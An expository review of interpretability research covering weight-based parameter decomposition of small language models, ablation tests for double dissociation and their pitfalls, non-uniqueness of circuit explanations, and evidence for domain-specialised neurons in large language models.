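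The researchers also tested how coherent VPD's subcomponents were. They showed a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final predictions, but only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1.

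### Feature splitting and repeatability

The researchers tested whether VPD suffers from feature splitting, as transcoders do, by running it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use, the number needed per token and the loss all stayed about the same. In the transcoders, the number of features in use grew with the number available.

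A second test measured how many individual pieces had split. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest. The VPD result is less impressive than it seems, because a piece with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run.

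Bushnaq and colleagues compared five runs that differed only in their random starting points, matching each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with about 0.13 before training. In the splitting test, the threshold for a close match was 0.5. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, but those trained on the final predictions scored 0.44.

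Repeated runs of the method on this model therefore find a similar number of subcomponents in use, but the subcomponents themselves vary. A researcher who names a subcomponent should check whether one with the same role appears in another run.

### Attention computations spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. VPD splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer, so a subcomponent can span several heads, and most subcomponents have weights in every head.

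Where a head looks depends on a score for each pair of token positions. Apart from a constant factor, the score that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when processing position $i$ is

$$z^h_{ij}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c\cdot R_{i-j}\,u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_j).$$

Here $c$ indexes the query subcomponents and $c'$ indexes the key subcomponents. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations at the two positions, $u^h_c$ is the part of the write vector that belongs to head $h$, and $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Each pair of subcomponents adds its own term, so a researcher can remove one pair and see how the scores change.

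In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The researchers traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent, needed at 96.7% of positions, and one key subcomponent, needed at 99.8%. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Of the query subcomponents they ablated, only the one in this pair had a large effect on attention to recent tokens. The heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, so they seem to copy different information from the same recent tokens.

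The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which the network needs at 16% of positions, mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make several heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text. A third pair links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", sometimes an unrelated one in a previous sentence. Behaviours in this layer are spread across several heads and share heads with one another, so individual heads are poor candidates for modules.

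### How the model predicts "her"

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To explain this prediction, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and lowered their importances again, this time requiring only that "her" remain likely. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each remaining subcomponent affected the others.

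The strongest path starts at "princess". Two subcomponents in the first feedforward block, one leading into the neurons and one leading out, respond to the word. The one leading out also responds to other female names and words, and to some unrelated contexts. A value subcomponent in the last attention block picks up this signal, and an output subcomponent writes it at the position of "lost", where it makes "her" more likely. The queries and keys involved are almost always active, so the model seems to copy this information through its general tendency to attend to the previous token. Ablating the output subcomponent in the original model changed the top prediction to "his".

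The other main path starts at "lost" and runs through the third feedforward block, where a subcomponent raises the probability of object pronouns. The first path supplies the pronoun's gender.

These two paths need only six subcomponents, but 150 remained when the researchers required the prediction to hold up against an adversary. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set of subcomponents.

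| Subcomponents kept | Others off | Others set at random | Others set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are sufficient to produce "her", and they even work for "The lady lost her crown". But they can't suppress the paths that favour other words, so they explain only part of the prediction. Even the larger set falls short of 0.586 under the adversary. With the other subcomponents off, both sets give "her" a higher probability than the original model does, which is also a warning sign because a faithful account should reproduce the model's uncertainty.

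The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown" and found 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the first set, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that make a pronoun more likely after "lost". A smaller version with six subcomponents also predicted "his" when they ran it on the sentence about the princess. This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless something signals otherwise.

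Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the gap between 6 and 150 casts doubt on much earlier work that found circuits by ablation without an adversary. The example supports their argument, but it also raises a problem for their own method, because they describe the two main paths and don't try to explain all 150. How a four-layer model handles even a single pronoun is therefore only partly understood.

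### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear function, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers chose one in the third feedforward block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of the letter "o". After this edit, which required no training, the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

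The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that adds a small low-rank matrix to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The edit is therefore evidence that the subcomponent detects emoticons fairly selectively, but fine-tuning works better when enough examples are available. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have several subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and they describe the example as cherry-picked.

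### Decomposing only what some inputs use

A researcher interested in one behaviour may not need to split the whole model. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried splitting only part of a model with the earlier stochastic method. They first tested the method on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the token that followed it. The method found the expected two steps, using one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix, and 11 in the second value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

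They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the directions of one or two of these in the first feedforward block made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other facts. For Bryant, they had to suppress two directions, one for his first name and one for his surname. The edit for Woods did not work in reverse, since the model still named him as the most famous athlete in golf.

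With so little data, most of the network's weights are not needed, so the method can put new computations into them and still reproduce the output. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that an invented mechanism could not depend on the other layers being replaced too.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) dealt with the problem by training on two streams of text, one containing the inputs of interest and the other ordinary text. The method has to explain the first stream with a few subcomponents. For the second, it can also use a remainder of unrestricted rank, which absorbs every mechanism that the chosen inputs don't need. Training on the ordinary text penalises subcomponents that interfere with the rest of the model.

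Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the same four-layer model, choosing code in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The run took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS, but at least 2 on every other language tested. The original model also uses many of them on other kinds of text, so they are not a CSS module, and deleting them all would damage its performance on that text too. Vigouroux and Sharkey had to pick out the few that were specific to CSS, such as one for indentation in CSS but not in Python.

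Researchers also applied weight decomposition to a 12-layer language model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some of which affected only one of the completions. Ablating the subcomponents for one completion removed it and barely changed the model's predictions elsewhere. Swapping the write directions in two pairs of subcomponents also swapped the completions. This is stronger evidence for the decomposition than good reconstruction, because the method is not trained to make such swaps work and the researchers tried no other pairs. However, short memorised phrases like these are an easy case.

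The inputs chosen for a targeted run also help determine how finely the method divides the network. In the four-layer model, the two Python prompts needed 77 subcomponents in a targeted run but 1,708 in the full decomposition. One reason is that pieces that always work together on a narrow set of inputs can merge.

Backup mechanisms are harder to handle because, when either of two mechanisms can produce the right output, the penalty on importances encourages the method to keep only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two separate ways, and their method missed many of the subcomponents involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS run. If someone used the method to erase knowledge from a model, a copy that the method missed could survive.

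### Doubts about larger models

Most of these results come from the method's developers or people working with them. The sharpest outside criticism is in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method. It reports that VPD works only on the four-layer model, and that its decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. The Python edits in the 12-layer model don't refute this, since they covered only two prompts. There is little reason to assume the results will scale until someone publishes a good full decomposition of a larger model.

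In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues accepted that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Abilities that are useful on almost every token may therefore be the hardest to isolate.

### Interactions between subcomponents

The model uses only 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents at a time, but this doesn't imply that it consists of a few large modules with weak links between them. It could use overlapping sets of subcomponents for different tokens, so that no boundary separates one group from another. Dividing the model into modules requires evidence about how the subcomponents affect one another.

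Bushnaq and colleagues made a rough estimate of how strongly the subcomponents leading into each layer's neurons interact there, using a score of the form

$$I_{c,c'}=\frac{\sum_i |u_{ic}||u_{ic'}|}{\sum_i u_{ic}^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_x |g_c a_c||g_{c'}a_{c'}|}{\sum_x (g_c a_c)^2}.$$

The first fraction measures how much subcomponents $c$ and $c'$ write to the same neurons $i$. The second measures how often they are important and strongly active at the same token positions $x$, where $g$ is the importance and $a$ the activation. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1. If two subcomponents write to the same neurons with equal weights and have activations of equal size, but the second is important at only a tenth of the positions where the first is, their score is about 0.1.

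In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large ones fell inside the groups that the clustering step formed, and others came from a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had many more interactions. It also kept only 848 subcomponents, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers, and the researchers suspect its decomposition is somewhat faulty.

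The pattern in the first layer resembles the blocks in Simon's matrix, but it is weak evidence for modules. The second fraction in the score measures almost the same thing the clustering step used to form the groups, so high scores within groups are partly guaranteed. The first fraction would be a more independent test if the researchers reported it separately. The score also doesn't measure whether an interaction changes the model's output.

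Unrelated mechanisms should in theory interact weakly, because interference between them would cause errors. Some groups also look sensible, such as one whose subcomponents come from the attention blocks of two layers and all respond to opening angle brackets. But the best way to form the groups is still unsettled. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner found that grouping subcomponents by shared importance recovered known mechanisms better than grouping them by their effects on the output, the opposite of what Mayner had expected. Mayner kept the shared-importance approach for the 67-million-parameter model, where the true groups are unknown.

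The subcomponents that interact with nearly everything also make the network harder to divide cleanly. Putting them in one module would tie that module to all the others, while copying them into every module would make the modules overlap. It might be more natural to describe the network as a shared core with many small, specialised pieces around it.

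## Testing by ablation whether two parts are separate

Methods for grouping units or splitting weights produce candidate parts, but they don't show that a network can lose one part and keep the other working. Ablating each part in turn tests this. If removing one part harms only the first of two functions, and removing the other part harms only the second, neuroscientists call the result a double dissociation. They treat it as the best evidence that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain. The same experiment is much easier in a neural network, because a researcher can remove any set of neurons or directions and put them back afterwards.

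### The procedure

The researcher first picks two functions and a way to score each, such as accuracy on sums and accuracy on matching verbs to their subjects. The candidate parts can come from any method. After scoring the intact network, the researcher removes part A, scores both functions, restores A, and does the same with part B. Suppose the results are:

| Network | Sums | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
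| Intact | 90% | 98% |
| Without A | 55% | 97% |
| Without B | 88% | 70% |
| Without a random part of equal size | 88% | 97% |

Ablating A lowers the score on sums by 35 points and on verbs by 1. This alone is weak evidence that the parts are separate, because any damage might impair sums before verbs. Ablating B rules that out, since it lowers sums by 2 points and verbs by 28. The last row shows that the effect depends on which units are ablated, not just how many. A single random group could be harmless by luck, so it is better to draw many, each with as many units from each layer as the real part has. The scores should also come from examples that weren't used to choose the parts, because otherwise the parts will look more important than they are.

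Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show why an ablation test needs a second function even when it has a random control. They found circuits for six tasks in five language models, using 1,000 examples per task, and tested them on 200 others. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, removing a task's circuit usually did more harm than removing random components of the same number and kind. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for one attribution method and 5.4 for another. The circuits shared most of their feedforward blocks, so the components that seemed specific to one task were largely common to all six.

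Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, and removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. Dividing a network into coarse units can therefore hide a real separation, while using finer units may produce a part that accounts for little of what the network does on any one input.

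### What to put in place of the removed activations

Zeros, averages and values from another input can give opposite answers about the same neurons.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the gap on rephrased questions and questions about new countries. But the gap barely changed when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their activations from other capital questions. These activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model relies on this almost constant signal, but there was no evidence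 that the signal carries information about a particular country.

Setting a part's output to zero can make the part look responsible for a function when it only supplies a constant that later layers depend on. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that zero may also be such an unusual value for a unit that it acts as a strong signal.

Using the average avoids the problem with constants, but like activation patching, it deletes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. This helps isolate a narrow task, because general language processing stays in place. But a part that does the same necessary job on every test input will seem to do nothing. The average can also be a value that the unit never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10,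 *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than using the average.

Values copied from another input are individually realistic, but they bring in information about that input. Yavuz asked three small models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar, but the models answered Simba when the activations of 12 neurons were copied in from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In similar puzzles, copying values from an unrelated puzzle also removed most of the margin, typically 85 to 92% of it, so part of the effect was disruption and is not evidence that these neurons hold the main character's identity. In a double dissociation test, this kind of disruption can make function B seem to depend on part A, because wrong information from A may upset B even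 if B never needed the right information.

Researchers can also search for the constant that does the least damage, an option that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares with the others. Any damage that remains is then unlikely to come from a poor choice of constant. Most researchers will find it easier to run two of the standard methods and investigate any disagreement between the results. Li and Subramani, for example, used zeros, then repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

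### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

To separate functions that share all their neurons, like the rotated paths in the two-path network, Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and split the result into blocks,

$$Qh = (z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}),$$

with one block for each function and a residual block for everything else. Their three levels of test differ in which matrices they allow:

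- At the level of neurons, $Q$ can only reorder the activations, so each block is a set of neurons.
- At the level of rotations, $Q$ can turn the axes but must keep them at right angles.
- At the level of bounded linear maps, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others.

A rotation may not be enough to separate two quantities. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores $a$ and $b$ as $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=b$, and later layers recover them as $h_1-h_2$ and $h_2$. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the activations are (4,1). Setting $h_1$ to zero changes $a$ to -1 and leaves $b$ at 1, but setting $h_2$ to zero changes both, giving $a=4$ and $b=0$. No rotation separates them, because the directions that carry $a$ and $b$, (1,0) and (1,1), are not at right angles. The linear map $z_A=h_1-h_2$, $z_B=h_2$ separates them. Zeroing $z_A$ and mapping back gives the activations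 (1,1), from which later layers recover $a=0$ and $b=1$. Zeroing $z_B$ instead gives (3,0), so $a$ is still 3 and $b$ is 0.

The limit on stretching prevents the map from separating two almost identical directions by magnifying tiny differences between them. Saha and colleagues limit the map's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. This ratio is 1 for every rotation and about 2.6 for the map in the example.

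To find $Q$, they train it together with simple linear readouts, so that $z_A$ alone is enough to give the answers for function A, and $z_B$ the answers for function B. Then comes the ablation. They run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and convert the activations back with $Q^{-1}$. Writing $\Delta_B(A)$ for the drop in accuracy on function B after removing part A, as before, their double dissociation index is

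$$\text{DDI}=\max\Big(0,\ \min\big(\Delta_A(A),\Delta_B(B)\big)-\max\big(\Delta_B(A),\Delta_A(B)\big)\Big).$$

The index subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect, so one strong result can't make up for a weak one. For the sums and verbs above, it is $0.28-0.02=0.26$.

### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Saha and colleagues applied the method to an unexplained result from neuroscience. Researchers had trained recurrent networks to each perform 20 simple tasks like those given to laboratory animals, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. With the softplus activation function, which is always positive and has no upper limit, the neurons usually formed clusters that were active in related tasks, and removing a cluster impaired mainly those tasks. With tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, clusters mostly did not form.

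*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) explains why removing a cluster has such selective effects. The researchers trained networks on 15 tasks and found that tasks with a step in common reuse the same pattern of activity, which they call a dynamical motif. For instance, a network remembers a direction by settling into one of a ring of stable states, and several tasks use the same ring. Removing one cluster of neurons harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. It disrupted the motif that turns a remembered direction into an output but left the earlier stage, in which the network takes in the stimulus, largely unchanged. Such clusters correspond to steps that tasks share rather than to whole tasks.

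Driscoll and colleagues also found clusters in tanh networks, but along directions that didn't line up with single neurons. Their explanation is that motifs interfere less when they occupy directions at right angles to each other. If activations can't be negative and training penalises large ones, the easiest way to do this is to give each motif its own neurons. Tanh networks can use any directions that are at right angles.

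Saha and colleagues could test this by ablation. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 of these tasks and picked two that should have nothing in common. One requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires the network to report the stronger of two stimuli. Judging by how much each neuron's activation varied in the two tasks, 74% of neurons in the softplus networks specialised in one of them, but only 30% in the tanh networks. The ablations gave these scores:

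| Parts removed | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better way to assign the tanh neurons raised their score only to 0.08. The tanh networks can lose either ability while largely keeping the other, but the researchers found no set of neurons whose removal has this effect. This is good evidence for Driscoll and colleagues' account.

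The exact scores deserve some caution because the search doesn't always find the best division. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map should score at least as high as the best rotation, but the softplus score is lower for linear maps. The scores for linear maps are also the best across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried, so they are probably somewhat too high.

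### Whether a flexible map creates the separation

Choosing from a huge number of linear maps might produce a separation that the network doesn't really have. Saha and colleagues tried to rule this out by applying the method that had separated unrelated tasks to pairs of tasks that ought not to separate. When one task included the other, or when two tasks shared their core computation, there was almost no separation: the best linear map scored 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

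Stricter controls used ten tanh networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Neurons and rotations gave scores near zero, while learned linear maps averaged 0.26. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The separation therefore depends on something the networks learned.

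| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Guessing gives 50% here, so accuracy can't normally fall by more than 37 points, and a score of 0.26 is about 70% of the practical maximum. The index isn't comparable between tasks with different chance levels unless it is corrected for them. In the last row, removing the residual harms both functions about equally, so these networks have two separable parts plus a good deal that both functions need.

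The experiment also shows that a probe can succeed on a direction the networks hardly depend on. A single direction in the networks' activations predicted motion strength quite well ($R^2=0.77$), and another did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues' results on image and language models don't include a behavioural ablation, although the paper's abstract describes them as dissociations under ablation. For images, they fitted one subspace to content and another to artistic style, using pictures of the same scene in different styles and of different scenes in the same style. They then looked up each new image's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In the image model Swin-Base, with a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace.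 The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with sets of neurons. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models. These results show that the two kinds of information can be read out separately, but not that the models use them separately, and Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the natural next step.

The subspaces are also fitted to functions that someone named beforehand, so the method can't discover a function that nobody thought of. It is best used after a structure-first method, which can supply descriptions of parts to test.

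### Lesions in a machine that engineers understand

Even a clear ablation result can suggest the wrong function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

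Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game when disabled. If disabling one transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stopped only *Space Invaders*, the two would form a perfect double dissociation. But Jonas and Kording call the idea of a *Donkey Kong* transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a transistor can appear specific to one game because the other two don't need its operation, though a game outside the test might.

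The lesions correctly identified which games depended on which transistors, but it would be a mistake to treat a game as a function of the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had run a single operation repeatedly. For a neural network, this means testing narrow tasks that differ in one step, then checking whether the damage extends to other tasks that need the same step. Driscoll and colleagues did this, which let them tie a cluster to delayed responses in general.

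### When several accounts pass

Many accounts of the same network can also pass a sound test. Méloux and colleagues counted 45,702 that passed for their small XOR network, most of which contradict one another. Fewer than 2% of the networks in the study had exactly one minimal match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

The problem seems to persist in somewhat larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a few tiny layers, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The tiny layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

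Yavuz looked for the same thing in pretrained language models, starting from an example in Cammarata's essay. In that example, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from Scar to Simba. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in the three smaller models, but did not test the original 18. For the *Lion King* question, removing 4, 7 or 8 neurons was enough to change the answer, depending on the model. Over all the puzzles, removing the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, removing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

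This is partly a threshold effect. If a model scores Scar only slightly above Simba, many small changes will switch its answer to Simba. Disjoint subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases with a small margin but only 4 of the 13 with a large one, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the data. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that a group is *the* mechanism unless one also reports the original margin.

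The circuit found for a task also depends on the choice of analysis. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods found circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether circuits that differ in this way are the same mechanism. It varied seven defensible choices of analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

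Some researchers reply to the non-uniqueness result that an account is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other accounts would do as well. This is reasonable for a fixed set of uses, but two accounts that match on every past test can predict different results for the next intervention. Another proposal is to prefer the simplest account, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments simplicity did not single out one account, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an account. They suggest validating an account against several criteria. They also see more promise in requiring an account to cover the whole network, with interventions to justify whatever it leaves out. Parameter decomposition has a similar requirement, that the unneeded pieces be removable in any combination.

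Perhaps no criterion will leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) takes a more modest approach, treating interpretability results as statistical estimates and analysing their variance.

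If removing part A harms only a network's performance on sums, and removing part B harms only its performance on verbs, then the two abilities can fail independently. This remains true even if removing other pairs of parts would give the same result, so the existence of other pairs weakens a claim of separability less than it weakens a full explanation of the network. The test doesn't show that A and B are the only such parts, or that either contains everything its function needs.

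### Checklist of faults

| Fault | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One function is more fragile | Random damage also harms it more | Look for the reverse result with the other part |
| The researcher chose the parts on the test examples | The effect shrinks on new examples | Use held-out data |
| The part supplies a constant signal | Zeroing does harm, but values from other inputs don't | Compare at least two replacement methods |
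| The replacement adds false information | The output moves towards the other input's answer | Copy from several unrelated inputs, or use the average |
| The part serves every task | Removing it harms unrelated tasks just as much | Test more than two functions |
| Accuracy hides the damage | Accuracy holds steady while the margin shrinks, or is already at chance | Report margins, and the largest possible drop |
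| The units are wrong | Every set of neurons harms both functions | Try rotations, then bounded linear maps |
| The map is too flexible | Shuffled answers or random maps separate equally well | Run both controls, and include functions that should overlap |
| The network carries the information but doesn't use it | A probe or a search for neighbours succeeds, but ablation has no effect | Rely on the ablation |
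| Another part can take over | Removing two parts does far more harm than the separate effects suggest | Remove parts in pairs and larger groups |
| The test measures a whole behaviour, not a step in it | The damage also appears in other tasks that share a step | Use narrow tasks that differ in one step |
| Other divisions work as well | A new method or starting point gives different parts with similar scores | Report the alternatives and how much they overlap |

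## Judging whether trained networks divide into functional parts

An ablation test shows whether two particular parts of one network can fail separately. Published studies seem to contradict each other on the wider question of whether trained networks in general divide into functional parts. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a division.

### Four kinds of task in six language models

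The best evidence that large language models divide by function comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). In people, different brain networks support language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. To find out whether language models have a similar division, the researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks: eight on language (such as matching verbs to subjects), twenty on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and nine on social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition).

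Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". The researchers used attribution to estimate how much each neuron in the feedforward blocks, at the last token of the prompt, contributed to the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

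The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then ran the models on one task while ablating the top neurons for another, replacing their activations with those from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. The pattern was the same in every model.

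| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain, so it heavily influences the average of 25.9. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating the neurons of other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating the neurons for other social tasks. The evidence for three separable groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for four.

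### How far the result depends on the set-up

Han and colleagues assigned the tasks to domains themselves, using what neuroscientists know about the brain networks. Many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the researchers describe the assignments as hypotheses. As a check, they clustered the tasks by neuron overlap without using the domain labels. When they set the number of clusters to four, the clusters agreed well with the domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The domains are therefore not arbitrary, but clustering can only sort the tasks it is given. If a model's main division were between, say, fiction and news, these tasks would not reveal it. Some of the tasks are also similar to each other, such as the eight formal ones that are calculations with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words.

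The choice of the top 0.1% matters more. The table shows what happens at other thresholds, with the accuracy drops for one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Drop within domains (points) | Drop across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
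| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but this overlap can't explain why the ablations also become less selective. Specialisation is strongest among the few neurons with the highest scores, and the wider set of neurons that a task uses is much less divided.

Even at 0.1%, the domains look more like loosely related groups of circuits than like four modules, each with a fixed group of neurons. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains also share far more than chance would give, since random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%.

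The ablation method inflated the damage because the replacement values came from a prompt with a different right answer. When the researchers instead used averages or zeros in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros, and the drop within language shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2 and 8.5. Damage was still greater within domains than across them in all four cases, so the separation remains, but the models depend on these neurons less than the main figure suggests.

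Shared vocabulary could also group the tasks, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. Han and colleagues therefore clustered the tasks by the text of their prompts, using four measures of similarity. The clusters from the best measure, a network that encodes the meaning of sentences, scored only 0.39 for agreement with the domains, and those from the model's own input word vectors scored 0.04. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after the researchers adjusted for each measure of text similarity, though the effect was much smaller with the sentence encoder (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47).

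These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The attribution scores come from the last token before the answer, so neurons that make numbers more likely would appear in every arithmetic task. That is unlikely to explain everything, because some formal tasks have answers such as "Yes" or "banana", but a control for answer type would be useful.

The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which handles the language tasks but scores 3 to 9% on the reasoning domains. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because it tends to rank the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. GPT-2 showed only a weak division, mostly between language and everything else, which is good evidence that the datasets alone don't create the pattern. It doesn't rule out that capable models group tasks by topic, because GPT-2 has also learned far less about the topics, and the top 0.1% of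 its neurons contains only about 37 neurons. A sharper control would give a capable model the same physical and social passages with a task that needs no reasoning, such as copying a word.

The study measured specialisation but did not test whether the groups of neurons interact weakly with one another, so it does not show whether the models are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

### Specialisation without reuse

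In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) reasoned that a well-organised network should use different weights for different operations, and the same weights when it performs one operation in two places. They examined individual weights rather than neuron overlap because a neuron can merely pass along signals for several computations.

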